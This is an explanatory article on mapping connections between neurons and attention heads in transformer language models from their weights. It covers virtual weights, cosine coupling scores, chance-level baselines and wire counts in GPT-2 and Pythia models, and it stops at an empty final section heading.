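# Mapping how neurons connect in trained neural networks without choosing a behaviour first

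## What a connection between two neurons is

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. The units pass numbers to one another, and millions or billions of stored numbers, called weights, determine how strongly each unit affects the next. A training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Even with a full account of the training, we wouldn't know what the finished network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out from the weights and from the numbers that flow through the network as it runs. One approach is to map which neurons influence which others across the whole network before choosing a behaviour to explain. Anyone making such a map has to decide what counts as a connection, which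 is not obvious in the networks behind current language models.

### Neurons with and without a shared weight

In a plain feed-forward network, the neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The connection from neuron A to neuron B is a single stored number, the weight on A's output in B's sum. If the weight is positive, A excites B, and if it is negative, A inhibits B.

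A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same neuron at every place in the picture, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows a 5-by-5 grid from InceptionV1, an image classifier, that links an early curve neuron to a more sophisticated one in a later layer. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so short pieces of curve excite the later neuron when they line up into a longer one.

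Transformers, the design behind language models, have no such number for a pair of neurons in different layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that much of this research uses, each vector is 768 numbers long. The vector starts as a code for the token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and all the layers exchange information through it.

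One of the two parts of each layer is the feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), and "neuron" from here on means one of its hidden units. Each neuron has a read vector $r$ and a write vector $w$, both with the same dimension as the residual stream $x$. At each token position, the neuron computes the dot product $a = r \cdot x$, applies a nonlinear function $g$, and adds $g(a)\,w$ back to the stream. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with 3,072 neurons each.

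In many newer models, including the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each neuron is gated, meaning that it has two reading vectors. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes how such a neuron computes a number from each vector, passes one number through a nonlinearity, multiplies the result by the other, and writes the product along a single output vector. An earlier neuron therefore has two links into a gated neuron, and the effect of each link depends on the value coming through the other.

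The other part of each layer consists of attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. A neuron reads the stream only at its own position. In each head, one matrix determines which positions the head attends to and another determines what it copies from them, and Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. Heads read from and write to the same stream as neurons, but each head uses many directions at once (up to 64 in GPT-2 small).

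Now take neuron $m$ in layer 3 and neuron $n$ in layer 9. No matrix in the model's files has an entry for this pair. But the stream is a sum of everything the earlier components have added, so neuron $n$'s input is a sum as well:

$$a_n = r_n \cdot x = \sum_c r_n \cdot \Delta_c$$

where $\Delta_c$ is whatever component $c$ added at that position. Neuron $m$'s share of the total is $g(a_m)\,(r_n \cdot w_m)$. The factor $r_n \cdot w_m$ stays the same whatever the text, and it does exactly the job of an ordinary weight: if it equals 0.5 and neuron $m$ puts out a 2, neuron $n$'s input rises by 1. Elhage and colleagues call such a product a virtual weight. The same recipe works when the two neurons act at different token positions and a head carries the signal between them. One puts the head's copying matrix between the two vectors and scales the result by how much attention the head pays to the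 source position. To compare pairs, researchers usually normalise virtual weights into a coupling score between 0 and 1.

Individual coordinates of the stream are poorly suited to identifying connections, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would change the coordinates without changing the model's behaviour. Dot products between write and read vectors stay the same under this rotation.

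The virtual weight simplifies the connection in two ways. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, by a factor that varies from token to token, so the true strength of a link varies around the computed one. The weight also describes only the direct path. Layers 4 to 8 can read neuron $m$'s signal and pass on something derived from it, or erase it. Elhage and colleagues report hints of erasure in some neurons whose read and write vectors point in nearly opposite directions, which would remove from the stream whatever the neuron has just read.

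### Too many neurons for the space

A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer transformer, on Elhage and colleagues' count, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and there are as many again in later layers. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, so it has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. Write vectors and read vectors therefore have to overlap, which gives almost every earlier neuron a nonzero virtual weight to almost every later one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), a preprint, counts about 620 million such pairs in GPT-2 small and scores all of them. Because almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, it is more useful to know whether the weight exceeds the chance level, the overlap that two randomly oriented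 directions would show.

Trained networks also seem to use this overlap. A high-dimensional space has a limited number of exactly perpendicular directions but an enormous number of nearly perpendicular ones. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Olah and colleagues found this in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the car signal goes to a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Their explanation is that this arrangement requires fewer neurons, and later layers can still recover which of the two was present as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

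Superposition is the leading explanation of why one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it as much as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible quality in common. This is a serious problem for mapping connections. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

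A common remedy is to analyse features instead of neurons. In most of this literature, a feature is a direction or a learned unit meant to stand for one interpretable property of the input, such as "this text is in French". One way to get features is to train a transcoder, a substitute for an MLP layer that reproduces the layer's output using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Transcoder units also have read and write vectors, so the virtual weights between them are calculated the same way. Using features doesn't remove the crowding, however. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note from Anthropic, describes a transcoder with 4,096 units in a model whose stream has 256 dimensions, and argues that even a perfect set of features would have to share those few dimensions. As a result, two features that are never active together on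 real text can have a large virtual weight between them that is useless or harmful. Such a weight is called an interference weight.

### Three senses of "connected"

Neuroscientists ran into a similar ambiguity and use a separate term for each meaning. *Time series analysis of coupled slow-fast neuron models* (2025) gives the usual division into structural connectivity (physical links), functional connectivity (undirected statistical dependence) and effective connectivity (directed causal relationships). All three carry over to artificial networks, although "activity" is a clearer word there than "functional", which suggests that the connection has a function.

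Two neurons have a structural connection if the weights let one influence the other. They have an activity connection if their activations vary together over some body of text or images. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) computes this by running the training examples through the network, listing each neuron's activation on every example, and correlating the lists. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026) does much the same with cosine similarity. Neither measure has a direction or indicates how the dependence arose, as *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* notes of the original concept in brain science.

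A causal connection exists if intervening on one neuron changes the other. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a neuron's signal by setting it to zero or to its average value. One then reruns the network and checks whether the other neuron changes.

Structural, correlational and causal measures of a connection can give different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose neuron A, in layer 3, is active on French legal prose, and neuron B, in layer 9, is active on closing brackets in computer code. A's write vector points in nearly the same direction as B's read vector, so the virtual weight is large and the structural connection is strong. On French legal prose, though, other components push B's input so far below zero that B stays inactive despite A's contribution. The two neurons are never active together, and their correlation is close to zero. Ablating A on French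 text changes B's input but leaves its output at zero. But forcing A to be active in the middle of a Python program, where B is already near its threshold, would sharply increase B's output. Unlike the structural connection, the causal connection therefore depends on the text and the kind of intervention.

If the two vectors are instead at right angles and both neurons respond to French, each reading it straight from the token codes, their activations rise and fall together even though the direct virtual weight is zero. If no other component relays a signal between them, ablating A does not affect B. This is bound to happen between neurons in the same layer, because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. *Functional connectivity in in vitro neuronal assemblies* treats functional connections between living neurons as a subset of the structural ones. That may be true of cultured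 cells, but it cannot hold in a transformer, where two neurons can be correlated without being structurally connected.

In practice the senses overlap considerably but are not the same. Wang took the pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small whose write and read vectors have a cosine of at least 0.5, positive or negative, and measured their activity on ordinary text. Their median absolute correlation was 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. This is clear evidence that strong structural links go with correlated activity, but the correlation is modest and does not show that the earlier neuron drives the later one. Wang states that the map shows potential connectivity and does not determine which channels the model uses on a given input. For this reason, some work maps structure and activity separately. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), another preprint, computes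 a "structural connectome" from the alignment of feature directions and uses it to constrain the interpretation of a separate map of joint activity.

### Mapping before choosing a behaviour

A map is behaviour-agnostic if it is drawn without first choosing a set of prompts, a task or an output. In circuit analysis, the researcher usually starts with something the model does and works back to the few components responsible, often by activation patching, which replaces a value in one run of the model with the value from another run.

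Maps vary in how much they depend on a choice of text or behaviour. Wang's scores for heads and neurons come from the weights alone. An activity map requires text, and a map made from news articles may well differ from one made from source code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* falls in between. It computes virtual weights by multiplying matrices, but then rates each one by its effect on the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens of training text. The ratings therefore depend on the training text, though not on a particular task. Researchers also tend to rely on specific behaviours when they check a finished map, because the obvious check is whether it contains mechanisms they already understand.

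### Where the practice comes from

Researchers have long published pictures of the first layer of weights in image models, because those weights connect directly to colour channels and look like images. Interpreting the weights between hidden layers was rare until the Circuits project, a series of articles that *Zoom In* introduced. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them, and claimed that one could read meaningful algorithms from the weights. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a good test of this claim, a small network built by hand using ideas drawn from the curve neurons in InceptionV1. Its neurons respond to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of radii and orientations, so for this family of neurons, at least, the interpretation was good enough to build similar neurons from.

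In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) turned the practice into a method and compared it with brain mapping. They point out that a wiring diagram of a brain shows which connections exist, while the weights of an artificial network also give the sign and strength of each one. For neurons in non-adjacent layers, they computed "expanded weights" by multiplying the intervening weight matrices together and ignoring the nonlinearities. They also found a case where expanded weights mislead. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect boundaries by responding to a change from coarse to fine texture in either direction. Fine texture on a given side excites such a neuron by one route and inhibits it by the other, and the two cancel in the expanded weights. The computed connection from a fine-texture neuron two layers back is therefore close to zero, although its influence is strong.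 The number of weights was also a problem. Voss and colleagues mostly looked at the largest ones and admitted that they did not know how much the many small ones mattered.

The residual stream removes part of the difficulty, since the direct path between two transformer components has no nonlinearity to ignore. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced composition scores for such paths, which measure how much one attention head reads from the directions an earlier head writes to, compared with what random matrices would give. In a two-layer model without neurons, the scores picked out a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and feeds several second-layer "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. A software bug had affected the published diagram of these scores. The corrected diagram kept the main link and added others,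 including links from a second first-layer head to two of the induction heads that rely on it, so the model had more composition than the original diagram showed. The group reported little success in understanding MLP layers, which contain the neurons and about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Wang's 2026 preprint extends the same score to neurons, and to every eligible pair of components in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

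## Scoring every connection from the weights

Wang scores a pair of neurons by the absolute cosine similarity between the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's read vector. The vectors in a model's files need preparation first, because neurons do not read the residual stream directly.

### From stored weights to a cosine

In GPT-2 and many models of its generation, a step called layer normalisation (LayerNorm) sits between the stream and every component that reads it. LayerNorm takes the stream vector $x$ at one token position, subtracts the average of its $d$ coordinates, and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned constant. With the learned multipliers collected in a vector $\gamma$ and the constants in $\beta$, a neuron with read vector $r$ receives

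$$r \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\tilde r \cdot x + r \cdot \beta, \qquad \tilde r = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, r$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. Only the division by $\sigma(x)$ depends on the text. The rest is a fixed linear operation, so one can build it into the read vector once and for all, which researchers call folding. In practice this means multiplying $r$ by $\gamma$, coordinate by coordinate, and then subtracting the average of the result from every coordinate. The constant $r \cdot \beta$ joins the neuron's bias, a fixed number that the neuron adds to its input, and has no effect on the score.

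The coordinates of a folded read vector sum to zero, so a component can't read anything that a writer adds equally to every coordinate. Wang therefore centres each write vector too, by subtracting its average. Centring leaves the raw dot product unchanged but changes the write vector's length, and therefore the cosine. Suppose the folded read vector is $(1,-1,0)$ and the write vector is $(11,9,10)$. Their dot product is 2, but their cosine is only about 0.08 because most of the write vector's length comes from the 10 added to every coordinate. After centring, the write vector is also $(1,-1,0)$, so the cosine is 1, while the dot product is still 2.

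According to Raschka's *RMSNorm*, most current models, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, have replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which takes less compute. RMSNorm rescales the stream but does not subtract the average. Its learned multipliers can still be merged exactly into the weights that follow, and *FlashNorm* (2024) uses this to speed up inference. Centring is not justified in these models, however, because neurons can read an offset shared by all coordinates just as they can read any other direction.

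In either case, the last two steps are to divide every vector by its length and then multiply the matrix of one layer's write vectors by the matrix of a later layer's read vectors. In GPT-2 small, each product is a 3,072 by 3,072 table of cosines, one for each pair of neurons across the two layers.

### What the cosine leaves out

If we ignore centring, the dot product of a write vector $(3,4,0)$ and a read vector $(4,3,0)$ is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$. Shrinking the write vector a hundredfold, to $(0.03, 0.04, 0)$, reduces the dot product to 0.24 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. The two connections therefore have the same cosine score, even though the first raises the later neuron's input by a hundred times as much as the second when the earlier neuron outputs 1.

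Reversing the write vector to $(-3,-4,0)$ would also leave the score at 0.96, although the earlier neuron would now inhibit the later one. The score doesn't include the later neuron's bias, so a neuron that needs a large input to become active can have the same score as one that is nearly always active. It also doesn't depend on how often the earlier neuron fires, so a neuron that responds to one rare word can score the same as one that responds on every line.

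The raw product is the better choice for questions about effects, such as which earlier neurons move a given neuron's input the most, or what ablating one of them is likely to do. It works better still when multiplied by the source neuron's typical output on real text, though the score then no longer depends only on the weights. The size of a raw product is also partly arbitrary. If a network's neurons turn negative inputs into zero, multiplying a neuron's read vector and bias by ten and dividing its write vector by ten doesn't change what the network computes, but every raw weight into that neuron rises tenfold and every raw weight out of it falls tenfold. GPT-2's smoother nonlinearity doesn't allow exactly this rescaling, so the lengths of its vectors carry some information. The cosine is unaffected by the rescaling and has a simple distribution for randomly oriented vectors, which makes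 it more convenient for searching a whole network.

### Heads, embeddings and the eighteen classes

Attention heads read and write through matrices instead of single vectors, so the cosine needs a more general form. If $W$ is the matrix through which a component writes and $R$ the matrix through which a later one reads, Wang defines the coupling as

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

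Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, $R$ is a single row $r$ and $W$ is a single column $w$. Their product is the dot product $r \cdot w$ and their norms are their lengths, so the formula reduces to $|r \cdot w| / (\lVert r \rVert \lVert w \rVert) = |\cos\theta|$. For two heads, the formula is the composition score of Elhage and colleagues.

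A head has four matrices, each 768 by 64 in GPT-2 small. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ determine where the head attends. It attends most to positions whose keys match the current position's query. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what the head copies, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes it to the residual stream. Their product, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^{\top}$, is the head's copying matrix.

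A head-to-neuron connection needs one score. For a neuron with unit read vector $\hat r$, it is

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_V W_O^{\top} \hat r \rVert}{\lVert W_O W_V^{\top} \rVert_F}$$

The product $W_O^{\top}\hat r$ expresses the neuron's read vector in the head's 64 output channels, and $W_V$ then weights each channel by how strongly the head can drive it. In the other direction, a neuron can affect a later head through its keys, its queries or its values, and each route gets its own score. With unit write vector $\hat w$, the score for the keys is

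$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_Q W_K^{\top} \hat w \rVert}{\lVert W_Q W_K^{\top} \rVert_F}$$

The key score includes the query matrix because a signal in the keys affects attention only if some query matches it. A score built from $W_K$ alone would count unmatched signals in full. The query score swaps the two matrices, and the value score uses the copying matrix.

Three more matrices complete the map: the token embedding, the positional embedding and the unembedding. The two embeddings write the initial codes for each token and its position into the stream, and the unembedding converts the final stream into a score for every possible next token. The map treats each matrix as a single unit, so a neuron's coupling to the token embedding shows how strongly it reads from token codes in general, but not which tokens matter. Counting the key, query and value routes separately gives 18 connection classes.

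| Writer and reader | Classes | Scores in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron to neuron | 1 | 622,854,144 |
| Neuron to head | 3 | 7,299,072 |
| Head to neuron | 1 | 2,875,392 |
| Head to head | 3 | 28,512 |
| Token embedding to head | 3 | 432 |
| Positional embedding to head | 3 | 432 |
| Head to unembedding | 1 | 144 |
| Token embedding to neuron | 1 | 36,864 |
| Positional embedding to neuron | 1 | 36,864 |
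| Neuron to unembedding | 1 | 36,864 |

A pair is eligible only if the writer acts before the reader. Neurons can influence neurons and heads only in later layers, and heads can influence other heads only in later layers. In GPT-2, a head can also influence neurons in its own layer, because the blocks are sequential and the attention heads write to the stream before that layer's MLP reads it. EleutherAI's Pythia models have parallel blocks, where the attention heads and the MLP read the same input, so a head can influence neurons only in later layers. Pythia models also have no positional embedding matrix, which leaves them with 14 classes.

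A given value of $C$ means different things for neurons and heads, although Wang presents it as a common scale for both. In Wang's analysis, $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines over all combinations of a reader's directions and a writer's directions, and it reaches 1 only if each side has a single direction. Suppose a head writes equally strongly along 64 perpendicular directions and a later head reads equally strongly along the same 64. Even though the heads' directions match perfectly, each direction matches only one of the 64 on the other side, so $C^2 = 1/64$ and $C$ is 0.125. That score would be unremarkable for a neuron pair. Comparing scores within a class is safer, as is converting them into distances from chance, which Wang goes on to do.

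Another reasonable score for heads is the projection kernel, from Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira's *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). It treats each of a head's matrices as a 64-dimensional slice of the stream and measures only how far two slices overlap. It adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the slices, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical slices. Unlike the composition score, it gives a weak channel as much weight as a strong one, and its score for keys does not involve the query matrix.

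The two scores rank all 9,504 eligible head pairs in GPT-2 small similarly, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlations range from −0.25 to 0.19. This disagreement matters because those are the pairs a map would show.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two rankings by checking how near the top each put known heads. Earlier work had found several types of head that take part in indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the right name. They added more heads of two of these types, for a total of 36 target heads out of the 144 in GPT-2 small. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also scored higher on average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and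 Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. For connections into values in GPT-2 small, however, two standard similarity measures clearly beat it. The labels also come mainly from one task, and the researchers acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships these labels miss.

The paper's diagrams show only the top 20 connections of each kind, and it leaves out the MLPs. Wang objects that the projection kernel discards how strongly a head uses each direction. That is a fair description of the trade-off, but it doesn't settle which score is better. Neurons have only one direction on each side, so the projection kernel is just the squared cosine and the objection doesn't apply. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that simplifying the weights first, for example by folding, substantially changes composition scores. Two maps of the same model may therefore differ just because one started from folded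 weights.

### Scoring billions of pairs

Neuron pairs make up over 98% of the scores in GPT-2 small. Their formula is simple, so the difficulty is the number of pairs, which reaches $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ in Pythia-6.9B. Wang scores every neuron pair by working through one pair of layers at a time. GPT-2 small has 66 ordered pairs of layers, and each gives a tile of 9.4 million cosines that takes up 38 megabytes. The program adds the tile to a running histogram, records its largest value, saves the pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, and discards the rest before computing the next tile. Anyone who later wants the score of a weaker connection can recompute it with one dot product.

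Heads are far fewer but more expensive per pair. The obvious method multiplies two 768-by-768 matrices for each pair, or about $10^{13}$ operations in total for the head-to-head classes in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-6.9B that figure is around $10^{17}$, and the matrices would fill 137 gigabytes, against 32 on the graphics card Wang used. But each of these large matrices is the product of two thin ones, so the same score can come from much smaller pieces. For connections into keys, the numerator is

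$$\lVert RW \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(X^{\top} (W_Q^{\top}W_Q)\, X\, (W_V^{\top}W_V)\right), \qquad X = W_K^{\top} W_O$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ belong to the earlier one. Every matrix inside the trace is only 64 by 64. This is an exact rearrangement, and it cuts the cost per pair by a factor of 144 in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B.

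The whole map takes 15 seconds to build for GPT-2 small, 4 minutes for Pythia-2.8B and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B, on one consumer graphics card. Computing time is not much of an obstacle at this scale, but the number of neuron pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so much larger models would take considerably longer.

### Effects that a direct score misses

Folding cannot remove the division by $\sigma(x)$, so a connection's strength still varies between token positions. At any one position, the division scales every source's input to a neuron by the same factor, so it doesn't change which source has the largest raw product with that neuron. In a chain of connections, each step has its own factor, so the uncertainty grows with the chain's length.

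A component can also work by changing $\sigma(x)$. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* discusses entropy neurons, which regulate a model's confidence by writing in directions that the unembedding barely reads. This lengthens the stream vector, so the final normalisation shrinks all the other signals. An entropy neuron therefore affects every prediction made while it is active, even though its direct coupling to the unembedding is close to zero.

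The same work compares two estimates of how much each head in GPT-2 small directly affects the output, one calculated from what the head writes and the other from intervening on the head. The estimates disagree in the ordinary model but agree in a version without LayerNorm. However, removing LayerNorm did not improve a fast approximation to activation patching that also includes indirect effects. The suggested reason is that other nonlinearities, in attention and the MLPs, cause most of the error. Normalisation therefore seems to be the main reason the weights mispredict the effect of a direct connection, but a smaller source of error for longer routes.

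Attention heads provide many of those routes. For a path from neuron $m$ through a head to neuron $n$, the virtual weight is

$$r_n^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, w_m$$

The head's attention and the normalisation factors at both readings scale this weight. Suppose $m$ writes $(0,0,5)$ and $n$ reads $(4,3,0)$. Their direct coupling is zero. A head whose copying matrix maps the third direction to the first converts $m$'s vector into $(5,0,0)$, so the path through the head has strength 20 at full attention.

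Wang's map scores the two halves of this path separately, as neuron to head and head to neuron. Multiplying those scores does not give the strength of the whole path. Neuron $m$ may feed one of the head's 64 channels while neuron $n$ reads another, so both halves score well even though no signal passes from $m$ to $n$. Scoring complete paths requires multiplying the weights through each head. An eligible pair of neurons in GPT-2 small has an average of 52 heads that could carry its signal, so the model has about 32 billion paths that pass through exactly one head.

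Neurons can also relay a signal, and GPT-2 small has 15,360 neurons between layer 3 and layer 9 that might do so. For a small change in the signal, a relay's contribution is the product of three numbers: the virtual weight into the relay neuron, the virtual weight out of it, and the slope of its nonlinearity at its current input. That slope is near zero when the neuron is well below its threshold and near one when it is strongly active. Some relays raise the final neuron's input and others lower it. Absolute cosines have no sign, so they can't show whether these contributions cancel. Even for a direct connection, the weight gives only the change in the later neuron's input, before its nonlinearity.

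### Neurons with two read vectors

None of the seven models that Wang mapped has gated neurons. In SwiGLU, a common gated design, a neuron with gate vector $r_g$, linear input vector $r_u$ and write vector $w$ adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(r_g \cdot x)\,(r_u \cdot x)\, w, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

to the stream, with $x$ now standing for the normalised stream vector. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) experiments with making the gate sharper or softer from token to token, and notes that modern transformers typically keep this SiLU function fixed. For large positive inputs SiLU returns roughly the input, and for large negative inputs it returns almost zero.

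The two links from an earlier neuron $m$ to a gated neuron $n$ have different effects. If neuron $m$ adds a small amount $\delta$ of its write vector to what neuron $n$ reads, the output of neuron $n$ changes by approximately

$$\delta\left[\mathrm{SiLU}'(a_g)\,a_u\,(r_g \cdot w_m) + \mathrm{SiLU}(a_g)\,(r_u \cdot w_m)\right]$$

where $a_g = r_g \cdot x$ and $a_u = r_u \cdot x$. When the gate is firmly closed, a strong link to the linear input has almost no effect. When the linear input is zero, the link to the gate has no effect to first order, however large its cosine.

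The signs of a gated neuron's links are also harder to interpret. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* points out that reversing both the linear input vector and the write vector leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a single link out of a gated neuron is therefore arbitrary, and interpreting it requires knowing whether the neuron's output is positive or negative on the text in question. An ungated neuron's output is usually positive when the neuron is strongly active, so a positive raw weight normally means excitation.

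Placing both read vectors in a two-row matrix $R$ and using the general formula would give a single score, but it would merge two links with different effects. It would also lower the maximum score. If the two read vectors are perpendicular and equally long, no single neuron writing to them can score above about 0.71. The same work found that most neurons' two read vectors are close to perpendicular across 12 models, including members of the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families.

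Perpendicular vectors can still respond to the same direction, since one halfway between them has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. The researchers suggest that neurons use this to detect one concept in two ways, which makes their detection more precise. A neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "well" appears to work like this. Both of its read vectors respond when the stream already points towards "well", and in the text the researchers sampled, the neuron was most active after "Oh", in a sentence that continued with "well".

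In a gated model, a search that scores each link separately can therefore miss a strong connection. Suppose an earlier neuron's write vector has a cosine of 0.45 with each of a later neuron's two read vectors, which are perpendicular. Both links fall below Wang's cutoff of 0.5. But the write vector's cosine with the plane spanned by the two read vectors is 0.64, so it is quite well aligned with what the later neuron detects.

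## Telling connections from chance alignment

GPT-2 small has about 623 million eligible neuron pairs, so many that some write and read vectors line up by chance. A map therefore needs a cutoff that excludes these pairs. For neurons, one can calculate exactly how large a cosine is likely to arise by chance.

### The cosines that luck would produce

Hold one neuron's write vector fixed and pick a later neuron's read vector at random, with every direction equally likely. Scale both to length one. Now rotate the whole space until the write vector lies along the first axis. Rotation doesn't change angles, so the cosine is now simply the read vector's first coordinate. The squares of the read vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate has an advantage over the others, so each square averages $1/d$:

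$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{1}{d}$$

With $d = 768$, the squared cosine between two random directions averages about 0.0013, so the typical size of a cosine is the square root of that, about 0.036. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so their average is zero and 0.036 is also their standard deviation.

A cutoff depends on the rare large values, which requires the full distribution. One way to draw a random direction is to draw $d$ independent numbers $g_1, \dots, g_d$ from a bell curve centred on zero and divide the list by its length. The squared cosine is then

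$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{g_1^2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_d^2}$$

A ratio of this form follows a standard distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)$. The probability that the absolute cosine exceeds a cutoff $t$ is

$$P(|\cos\theta| > t) = \frac{\int_t^1 (1-s^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,ds}{\int_0^1 (1-s^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,ds}$$

For $d = 768$ the exponent is 382.5, so the integrand shrinks extremely fast as $s$ grows. It is 1 at $s = 0$, about $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ at $s = 0.2$ and about $10^{-48}$ at $s = 0.5$. A random pair exceeds 0.2 about twice in every hundred million draws, and multiplying the exact probability by the number of pairs gives an expected count of 13.8. Wang sets these expected counts beside the actual counts in GPT-2 small:

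| Absolute cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 13.8 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.25 | 0.0013 | 55,991 |
| 0.30 | $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | $4.4 \times 10^{-41}$ | 2,066 |

The largest cosine among 623 million random pairs would probably be about 0.22, while the largest in GPT-2 small is 0.89. Chance explains almost none of the model's cosines above 0.20, but only about one pair in 4,400 has a cosine that large. Most of the distribution follows the curve for random directions.

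Wang calls a neuron pair a "wire" if its absolute cosine is at least 0.5, although a cutoff of 0.23 would already exclude nearly all chance alignments. With the lower cutoff, the average neuron has about four connections, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. The 2,066 wires can involve at most 4,132 of the model's 36,864 neurons, so almost nine in ten neurons have no wire.

A pair at the chance level is still connected. Its virtual weight is small but acts whenever the earlier neuron is active. Suppose 1,000 earlier neurons are all active with equal strength, and each has a random cosine of typical size 0.036 to the same later neuron. Their contributions partly cancel, but the typical total is $0.036 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 1.1$, more than twice what one neuron with a cosine of 0.5 would add at the same strength. The cutoff finds pairs whose alignment chance is unlikely to explain,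 but it may leave out much of a neuron's input.

### Wires in seven models

All seven models that Wang mapped have wires, in very different numbers:

| Model | Stream dimensions | Neuron pairs | Wires | Wires per billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.62 billion | 2,066 | 3,300 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 768 | 0.62 billion | 376 | 600 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 0.62 billion | 725 | 1,200 |
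| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 4.6 billion | 3,124 | 670 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 16.5 billion | 6,001 | 360 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 52 billion | 2,389 | 46 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 133 billion | 1,837 | 14 |

GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo-125M have the same number of layers, neurons and stream dimensions, yet GPT-2 small has more than five times as many wires. The number of wires depends on more than a model's size. The counts don't show whether the difference comes from the training data, the training procedure or some detail of the design.

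The share of pairs that are wires falls steeply in the larger models, which may be partly because the cutoff is fixed at a cosine of 0.5. That is 14 times the typical random cosine in a 768-dimensional stream but 32 times in Pythia-6.9B, where the typical random cosine is 0.016. Very strong alignments still occur in Pythia-6.9B, where the largest cosine is 0.78. A cutoff set at a fixed multiple of the chance level would give different totals, so someone comparing models of different widths should probably look at both cutoffs.

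There seems to be no independent replication or published criticism of this neuron census yet. Wang's preprint is from August 2026, and the code is public, so checking the GPT-2 small figures should take little work. The closest related evidence comes from gated models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* measured the cosines among each neuron's own reading and writing vectors, and found many outliers in almost every layer. This suggests that unusually strong alignment isn't limited to Wang's seven models, but the measurements compare vectors within one neuron, so they aren't direct evidence about connections between neurons.

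### Comparing attention heads with similar pairs

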